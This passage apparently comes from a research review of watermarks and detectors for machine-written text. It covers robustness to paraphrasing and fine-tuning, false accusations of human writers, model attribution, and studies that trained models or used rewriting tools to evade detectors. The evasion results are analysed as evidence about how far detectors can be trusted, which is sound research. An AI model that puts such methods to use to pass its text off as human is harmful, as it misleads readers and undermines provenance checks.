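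This advantage disappears if the unmarked weights are already public. Saito and colleagues trained Llama-3 and Qwen3, whose original weights anyone can download, so their experiments show what Meta or Alibaba could have done before release. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) state this limit for their method, which changes only the model's final layer so that the context selects among 254 fixed green lists. The method produces a strong signal, but it raised perplexity from 13.1 to 15.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 6.2 to 7.1 for Microsoft's phi-4. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on three benchmarks did not change significantly. The watermark in *OpenMarkX* lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by less than half a point on each of four benchmarks, but a watermark of the same kind reduced task accuracy by 8.4% in an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B.

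The signal also has to appear at whatever sampling settings users choose. When Bakshi and colleagues tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning method of Xu and colleagues, they detected 99% of texts at a 1% FPR if the model always picked its most probable token, but only 25% under ordinary random sampling. Always picking the most probable token made the text very repetitive, and 58% of its three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3% under random sampling. Xu and colleagues sampled from the 50 most probable tokens, a setting between these two, which may partly explain their much better results. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, left the method out of their tests because they couldn't get sufficient text quality when training with it.

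### Rewritten text

People often reword a model's text before they use it. Saito and colleagues simulated this with Dipper, a paraphrasing model, at the strongest settings its developers had tested. PUPPET's AUROC, averaged over the three tasks, fell only from 99.7 to 98.5. The green list's fell from 99.7 to 71.2, and Unigram's fell the most, from 95.5 to 46.3.

Saito and colleagues suggest that watermarks depend on the exact tokens, which paraphrasing replaces, while PUPPET may teach the model sentence structures and habits of style that survive. They say that this is an interpretation, which they did not test. Their results for untrained models suggest another explanation:

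| Text | AUROC before Dipper | AUROC after Dipper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 answers, untrained | 97.1 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3 answers, PUPPET | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3 essays, untrained | 87.0 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3 essays, PUPPET | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B essays, untrained | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B essays, PUPPET | 85.6 | 96.5 |

Paraphrasing with Dipper made the untrained models' text easier to detect, although that text had no trained signal to preserve. Dipper is itself a language model, and OpenAI's 2019 detector probably responds to its style. Much of PUPPET's apparent robustness may therefore come from Dipper. Dipper's style doesn't make watermarks easier to detect, because watermark detectors test only for the pattern set by the key.

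Some of the trained signal seems to survive paraphrasing. After paraphrasing, PUPPET's essays still had a higher AUROC than the untrained model's, by about 3 points for Llama-3 and 6 for Qwen3-8B. Saito and colleagues could check how much the detector reacts to Dipper by paraphrasing the human essays too. If the detector also flagged those, a high score after paraphrasing would be weak evidence that a model wrote the original.

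The result also depends on the detector. After Saito and colleagues trained Llama-3 with MAGE, paraphrasing the model's summaries lowered MAGE's AUROC from 95.4 to 84.9. Paraphrasing the untrained model's summaries lowered it by about as much, from 97.2 to 86.9, so training gave no protection in this case. With FakeSpotAI, the largest drop was 5.2 points.

Xu and colleagues tested another paraphrasing model, Pegasus, at three strengths. On Llama-2-7B's news text, paraphrasing lowered the AUROC of their learned watermark from 0.9989 to 0.9915 at the mildest setting and 0.8490 at the strongest. The green-list watermark's AUROC fell from 0.9509 to 0.7490 and 0.6965 at the same settings. When they added paraphrased text, labelled as watermarked, to the detector's training data, the learned watermark's AUROC rose to 1.0 at all three strengths. The improvement partly carried over to text paraphrased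 by Dipper, where AUROC stayed above 0.99 on news but fell to 0.8659 on Llama's safety answers at the strongest setting.

A detector can achieve such scores by learning to recognise the paraphrasing model. In a similar experiment with random word replacement, Xu and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B's detector on altered text. Its AUROC was then 0.9939 on intact news text and 1.0 when random tokens replaced half of the text. Replacing half of a text can't strengthen the model's signal, so the detector was almost certainly reacting to the random tokens. The network of An and colleagues learned to recognise edits in much the same way. Such a detector might flag people who run their own writing through a paraphrasing tool.

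Without this extra training, replacing a fifth of the tokens in Llama's news text reduced the learned watermark's AUROC to 0.5423, while that of the sampling watermark EXP stayed at 1.0.

Detectors that look for a particular pattern of token choices should be less prone to mistake a paraphraser's style for the signal, but their results on paraphrased text are mixed. After Qwen2.5-14B paraphrased Llama-2-7B's text, Bakshi and colleagues caught 90.7% of it at a 1% FPR. Their method selects the green list by meaning, so a paraphrase tends to get a similar list. Without meaning-based selection, the rate was 76.2%. The *OpenMarkX* watermark survived less well. Its detector catches about 92% of unaltered text at a 1% FPR, but caught 32% after one round of paraphrasing by Qwen3.5-9B and 17% after three.

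### Who gets flagged by mistake?

A provider can calculate the false positive rate of a green-list test in advance, at least approximately, and the rate is about the same whether a student, a journalist or another language model wrote the unmarked text. Zhao and colleagues' method, MarkTune, keeps this advantage even though it uses reinforcement learning.

A provider that trains a classifier can only count the classifier's mistakes on a particular collection of human writing, and the count may differ on another. The detector of Bakshi and colleagues has the same limitation, although it isn't a classifier. It compares a text's probability under the marked and unmarked models, and the typical result for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

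Xu and colleagues measured such a shift by changing the source of the unmarked text. Their detector for OPT-1.3B had an AUROC of 0.9985 in separating the model's news text from human news, but only 0.9053 when Llama-2-7B had written the unmarked text. The green list's AUROC hardly changed (0.9698 and 0.9760), as expected from its statistics. Adding Llama's text to the training data as unmarked examples raised the learned detector's AUROC against Llama's text to 0.9994.

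Adding another model's text to the training data can weaken detection against human text. For Llama-2-7B's safety answers, adding OPT's text raised AUROC against OPT from 0.9633 to 0.9901 but lowered it against human text from 0.9783 to 0.8929. A provider also can't collect examples from models that don't exist yet, or from every kind of human writer.

A style-based detector could repeatedly flag people whose natural style resembles the trained signal. With a green-list test, false alarms on a student's different essays are mostly independent because the lists change from token to token. At a 1% FPR, the chance that the test flags both of two essays is about 1 in 10,000. But a student's style carries over from one essay to the next, so a style-based detector with the same FPR could flag the same student in every hundred each time.

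PUPPET leaves the detector unchanged, so a person's essay gets the same score before and after the model is trained. The trained model's text scores higher, so the provider can raise the threshold and wrongly flag fewer people. For essays, though, human and model scores still overlap considerably. With the threshold above the scores of all 200 human essays, the detector missed 49 of the trained Llama-3's 200 essays.

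When the detector trains alongside the model, as in the method of Xu and colleagues, its classification of human writing can also change, so a new version might flag a writer whom the previous one did not.

A learned detector can still have a fairly stable false positive rate. In *OpenMarkX*, a threshold set to flag 1% of human web texts flagged 1.06% of new human texts from the same collection and 0.82% of outputs from Qwen3-4B. During training, a penalty discourages the network from consistently favouring particular tokens, which should make a writer's favourite words less likely to trigger a false alarm. The rates are encouraging, but the human texts used to set and test the threshold came from one source, so the results don't show how the detector would treat student essays, for example. Saito and colleagues urge the utmost caution wherever a false accusation could do significant harm.

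### Tracing one model

A signal trained for one detector may not help another much. Saito and colleagues trained Llama-3 models with OpenAI's detector, then tested them with five others. Three of these (FakeSpotAI, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars) already detected nearly all of the untrained model's text, so they had almost no room to improve. With MAGE, average AUROC fell by 0.7 points, although training for MAGE had raised it by 1.0. With RADAR, it rose by 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 after training for RADAR.

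Saito and colleagues conclude that the gains are largely specific to the detector used in training. The MAGE result supports this, but nearly three quarters of the RADAR gain carried over, so the evidence is weaker than one might expect from five detectors.

If only one detector can pick up the signal, a provider can still trace its own model, because it can run that detector after release. Relying on one detector may even help, since a signal that every detector picks up would show that a machine wrote the text, but not which model. But a teacher who uses a public detector needs it to recognise text from any model, including those whose providers trained for a different detector or for none.

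Saito and colleagues tested whether PUPPET could help a provider tell its model from another company's. They used OpenAI's detector to compare text from a trained model with text from an untrained one, and measured how often the trained model's text scored higher:

| Models compared | Answers: AUROC | Summaries: AUROC | Essays: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 and Qwen3-8B, both untrained | 59.0 | 72.3 | 77.7 |
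| Llama-3 after PUPPET, Qwen3-8B untrained | 94.5 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama-3, both untrained | 41.0 | 27.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after PUPPET, Llama-3 untrained | 88.0 | 59.7 | 71.1 |

Training Llama-3 made attribution much more reliable. On long answers, AUROC rose from 59.0, not far above guessing, to 94.5. Results were much weaker when Qwen3-8B was trained, because untrained Llama-3 already scores high on this detector and training raised Qwen3-8B only to about the same level. On summaries, the two models remained hard to tell apart.

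Saito and colleagues call the results preliminary. A more basic difficulty is that the detector gives each text a single score for how machine-written it seems. If two providers trained their models with the same detector, texts from both would score high, and the score couldn't show whose model wrote a text. Each provider would need a different detector, or at least a signal that others don't share. Saito and colleagues also report no attribution results for paraphrased text, where Dipper's own style could make attribution even harder.

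Separate learned watermarks avoid this difficulty. *OpenMarkX* describes a test of three models, each with its own watermark and detector. At a nominal FPR of 1%, each detector flagged between 90.9% and 92.2% of its own model's outputs and between 0.4% and 1.3% of each other model's. This is stronger evidence for attribution than PUPPET's, because all three models had a watermark and the test used a strict threshold.

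### After further fine-tuning

Users of open models often train them further, for instance to follow instructions or solve maths problems. They may also quantize a model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Either change could weaken a watermark, even though the user isn't trying to remove it.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested several watermarks in Llama-2-7B after such changes. The table covers GaussMark and a distilled green list, which a model learns by imitating another model that has a green-list watermark. It shows the share of 200-token news continuations that each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate. In the fine-tuning rows, training updated all of the model's weights.

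| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Maths instructions, 500 steps | 75% | 69% |
| Maths instructions, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| General web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| General web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Quantization barely affected detection, but fine-tuning on general web text removed most of it. Fine-tuning on maths did less damage, and much less when it changed only a small adapter. After 2,500 steps of adapter training on maths, detection was still 99% for the distilled green list and 96% for GaussMark. Each figure comes from just 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little.

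These results may overstate how well the signal survives in specialised models, because the test text was news and the fine-tuning was on maths. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the signal weakened faster on the kind of text used in fine-tuning. Bakshi and colleagues saw the same thing in 2026 after fine-tuning watermarked Llama-2-7B models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. At a 1% FPR, their detector still caught every news text but only 69.9% of answers to instructions. GaussMark caught 77.5% of news texts and 30.1% of answers, and a distilled green list caught 95.2% and 9.0%. A provider that tests only news text could believe that its watermark had survived when most of the model's everyday answers no longer carry it.

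The signal still weakens with newer methods, but more slowly. In *OpenMarkX*, detection on Llama-3-8B at a 1% false positive rate fell from 92% to 43% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths instructions, and to 17% after 1,500. Detection of a distilled green list fell from 83% to 20% and then 8% at the same points.

Users also merge models by combining the weights of two or more versions. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a watermark that survived all the merging methods tested, including repeated merges of fine-tuned versions, and did much better than a distilled green list.

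Longer exposure to the watermark during training seems to help. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into a small GPT-2 model with about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, the detector caught 81% of texts at a 1% FPR, compared with 48% for the shorter training. It caught 91% when the model was trained on watermarked text from the start of pretraining. On general web text the gain was smaller, from 47% to 63% with longer training and to 57% with watermarked pretraining. Training on this scale would be expensive for a large model.

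There is much less evidence about signals trained with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues report that MarkTune remained detectable after the changes they tested on open weights. Xu and colleagues leave open whether their detector would still recognise the model after an update. Saito and colleagues don't report a fine-tuning test for PUPPET, which trains on only about 5,000 prompts per task. If durability depends on how much training the signal gets, as the GPT-2 results suggest, PUPPET's signal could fade quickly. A provider that updates its own model can repeat the PUPPET training within a day, but it can't retrain copies that other people have downloaded and changed.

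## What does making text harder to detect cost in quality?

Some people want a model's text to pass as human, and the training described so far can be reversed to lower a detector's score. By the covariance rule, a small push in this direction can improve or damage the text. Detection researchers have measured the effects of larger pushes, mainly to learn how far to trust detectors.

### Drifting away from the base model

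In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama-2-7B to lower the score that OpenAI's 2019 detector gave their text, and allowed the versions to differ from the base model by different amounts. GPT-4 then compared each version's text with the base model's and chose the more fluent and coherent one.

| Drift from base model | Detector's AUROC | GPT-4 prefers the new text | Perplexity on human text |
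| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 | – | 8.7 |
| Small | 0.71 | 54.6% | 8.9 |
| Moderate | 0.62 | 52.1% | 9.0 |
| Large | 0.28 | 41.1% | 11.7 |

The last column measures how well each model still predicts text that people wrote. Repetitive output can't make this score look better, as it can with ordinary perplexity, but the score doesn't directly measure the quality of the sentences the model writes.

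GPT-4's preferences rise slightly and then fall, much like the task score in the example with five responses. The rise is doubtful, though, because human raters leaned towards the base model. Nicks and colleagues showed raters 182 pairs of short passages, with two raters for each pair, and 61% of the judgments favoured the base model. Both raters preferred the base model in 41% of pairs and the new text in 19%, and they disagreed on the remaining 40%. Individual pairs were evidently hard to judge, since that is not far below the 48% disagreement expected if each rater had picked the base model at random 61% of the time. The overall preference is still clear, because when the raters agreed, they chose the base model in about 75 pairs and the new text in about 35.

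The people judged a model trained against a commercial detector, while GPT-4 judged models trained against OpenAI's. The people also chose the text they thought was better overall, while GPT-4 chose the text it rated more fluent. Either difference could explain why the results conflict, so the safest reading is that mild drift lowers quality only a little and probably doesn't improve it.

The printed samples are similarly mixed. Given the start of a news report from San Salvador, the base model continued with El Salvador's inflation rate, while the trained model switched to Pakistani cricket. But the trained model generated a plausible history of the banana, whereas the base model generated a claim that most bananas in shops aren't really bananas.

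The least constrained run, which trained a model against another commercial detector, produced nonsense. The model continued an abstract about brain imaging with text about two British Army battalions lost at Singapore. The detector's AUROC was 0.06.

### Fooling a detector without writing like a person

A model that imitated people perfectly would bring a detector's AUROC to 0.5. At 0.06, the detector still separates human text from model text well, but it labels them the wrong way round. Anyone who knew this could reverse its scores and get an AUROC of 0.94.

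Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*, found the same overshoot with replies to online comments. Training Mistral-7B against Fast-DetectGPT lowered the detector's AUROC on the model's replies from 0.72 to 0.18. Reversing the detector's verdicts raises the AUROC to 0.82, which is higher than before training.

The AUROC of a detector that compares writing style fell only from 0.96 to 0.95. This detector had the advantage of a sample of the original model's writing, which a teacher with a single essay may not have. Training against the style detector itself also left its AUROC at 0.95. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that human styles vary too much to give the model a single target; for example, one person writes everything in capitals and another uses none.

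One of the paper's examples shows what the model changed instead. In a discussion of George R.R. Martin's fantasy novels, the original model wrote casually about being on the edge of its seat. The trained model wrote clipped phrases with no subject and ended with "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative." Fast-DetectGPT may rate this as less predictable, but few people would write it in a casual online reply.

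Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Residuals of Humanity*, measured such changes across 66 test texts in a contest on detector evasion. Before training, the detector they trained against classified one text as human, and afterwards it classified 65 as human. The texts changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 551 | 374 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 47.8% | 41.4% |
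| Repeated word pairs | 13.8% | 22.3% |
| Repeated runs of three words | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 41.9 | 52.7 |

The loss of variety is larger than it looks, because the texts also became shorter, and shorter texts normally repeat words less because they have less room to do so. The texts did become easier to read, presumably because they used shorter words, since their sentences grew slightly longer, from about 25 words to 27.

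The repetition is more likely a side effect of training that didn't reward good prose than the reason the detector misclassified the text as human. Another trained version produced even more repetitive text, and the detector misclassified it less often.

The advantage carried over only partly to detectors the model had not trained against, and the team finished in the middle of the contest's ranking. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that evading a detector doesn't necessarily make text more human-like. However, they had no human ratings, and some readers may prefer the shorter, simpler texts.

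### Rewriting tools

Commercial tools that rewrite machine text to make it seem human can do more obvious damage. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) read samples from 19 of these tools and sorted the tools into three tiers by quality. GPT-4o then compared each original with its rewrite and rated the rewrite more fluent in 26.0% of comparisons for the best tier, 14.7% for the middle tier and 2.7% for the worst. If rewriting had no effect on fluency, the figure would be about 50%.

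Some faults are clear without a judge. The worst tools inserted invented citations, rows of question marks and meaningless phrases. Others turned university-level essays into school-level ones or added punctuation errors. The evidence has limits, because there were only 25 samples per tool and Masrour and colleagues work for the company that sells the Pangram detector. The company benefits if its customers think badly of such tools.

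They also trained a rewriter specifically to evade their own detector. The rewritten text was usually less fluent, and GPT-4o rated it above the original in only 14.1% of comparisons. The detector still flagged 93.2% of the rewritten texts at its usual threshold.

A rewrite can also read well but get the facts wrong. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) checked whether 11 commercial tools preserved the numbers, names and quoted phrases in the source text. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any.

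That range overstates the number of false statements. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, and 9 of the 15 quoted phrases were terms, sample lines or rhetorical questions, which a writer can often reword without harm. The tools altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of texts. Each figure comes from about 20 texts, so one text changes it by about five percentage points.

The checking program also flags some harmless changes and misses some real errors. It counts a change from "two decades" to "twenty years" as an error. But it missed a rewrite that turned advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. Only AI systems checked the program's accuracy.

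Evading detection doesn't seem to require these errors. Tools that evaded detection more often tended to preserve fewer details, with a correlation of −0.46, but the confidence interval (−0.65 to 0.08) includes zero. The two tools that evaded detection least often still altered details in 45% and 55% of texts. With only 11 tools, a moderate link remains possible, but careless rewriting explains the results at least as well.

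### When people and model judges disagree

The fluency figures for both trained models and rewriting tools come from model judges, whose judgments can differ sharply from readers'. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a model judge chose stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, in 98.3% of comparisons, while human readers chose them in 55.2%.

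Model judges also favour machine text over human text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters found stories by people and by models about equally good, with significant differences on only two of 11 qualities, both in favour of the models. The model judge strongly favoured the machine stories and gave all of them perfect marks on several qualities, including originality.

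The gap was even larger in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific literature. Experts ranked the human-written reviews first, but an automated judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness on the Elo scale used in chess, and rated GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. Taken literally, these ratings mean the judge would prefer the human-written review less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

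GPT-4o judged the rewriting tools by comparing ordinary machine text with a version meant to look less like machine text, so this bias toward machine style would count against the rewrite whatever a human reader thought of it. The 26.0% for the best tier may therefore exaggerate the loss in quality. The bias is less likely to explain the 2.7% for the worst tier, given the invented citations.

But adding a few points to every rewrite's score would not correct for the bias. In the experiments of Nicks and colleagues, the model judge rated the less detectable text more favorably than people did. That text came from a pretrained model without an assistant's style, so the judge may have been responding to something else. Showing that evasion leaves quality unchanged requires human readers, and few of these studies used any.

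### Imitating good writers

The strongest evidence from human readers comes from a study that didn't train models against a detector. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words by language models and by writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each excerpt imitated a well-known author. Some models had only instructions and examples, while others had been trained on that author's complete works.

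The readers didn't know who had written each excerpt. The table shows how often they preferred the machine excerpt for writing quality. The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Machine excerpts | Flagged by Pangram | Trained writers prefer the machine | General readers prefer the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | 97% | about 27% | about 57% |
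| Trained on the author's books | 3% | 58% | 70% |

(The odds ratios for the second row, 1.87 and 5.42, sound more dramatic because each divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the effect.)

Here detectability nearly vanished while quality rose, at least by these readers' standards. Training on one author's books made the models' vocabulary, rhythm and voice more like those of an admired writer, which also removed the cues the detector relied on. Training against a detector rewards a model only for removing those cues, which it can do in many ways that don't improve its writing.

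The same training made the writing both better and harder to detect, so this result doesn't show that lower detectability improved quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues had no version that was equally good but easy to detect. The 3% is also only one flagged text out of 30 machine excerpts, one for each of 30 authors. And a model that can sustain a voice for 450 words may still fail to keep a novel coherent.

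Without such training, a model can produce text that is hard to detect but poor in quality. In tests by Anand and colleagues, Pangram seldom flagged text from pretrained models, but some of that text was garbled.

### Which cues does the detector use?

How much quality a text loses in escaping a detector depends largely on whether the detector's cues are marks of good writing or machine clichés. Removing a cliché usually improves a text, but correct grammar can be a cue too. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports that experienced readers know people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. Text that avoids this cue has to contain errors, and some rewriting tools introduced them.

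Likelihood-based tests rely on predictability, which good and bad writing can share. A stock phrase is predictable, but so is the right word in a clear explanation. A model can become less predictable by finding a fresher expression or by drifting off topic, for example from brain imaging to Singapore, and the detector's score doesn't distinguish between these changes.

Russell and colleagues show that a detector's cues can differ greatly from a reader's. They asked five people who often use language models for writing to judge 30 human articles and 30 machine articles that a model had tried to make seem human. The majority vote was correct on all 60. Binoculars detected only 6.7% of the machine articles and Fast-DetectGPT 23.3%, although Pangram detected at least 90%.

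These readers looked for stock vocabulary, formulaic structure and a lack of originality. Most of these are faults in the writing, so a model that removed them would probably write better and be harder to detect. The articles had evaded some automatic detectors but still had these faults. But one of the five readers missed all 30 machine articles, and in an earlier test, people who seldom used language models for writing identified machine text little better than chance.

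The same rewriting can make text harder for one detector to recognise and easier for another, so a claim that text is harder to detect needs to name the detector. When Wang and colleagues ran machine-written versions of US government texts through a rewriting model, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86, while Binoculars' rose from 0.54 to 0.65.

In the study of literary imitation, trained writers tended to dislike the prompted models' excerpts that Pangram scored as more machine-like. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link, and two other measured features brought the total to only about a quarter. After the models had trained on the imitated authors' books, cliché density accounted for an insignificant 1.3% of the link.

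General readers didn't penalise the more detectable excerpts even before that training, so they may not notice when the machine style is removed. Removing it may still matter a good deal for a novelist whose readers are fellow writers.
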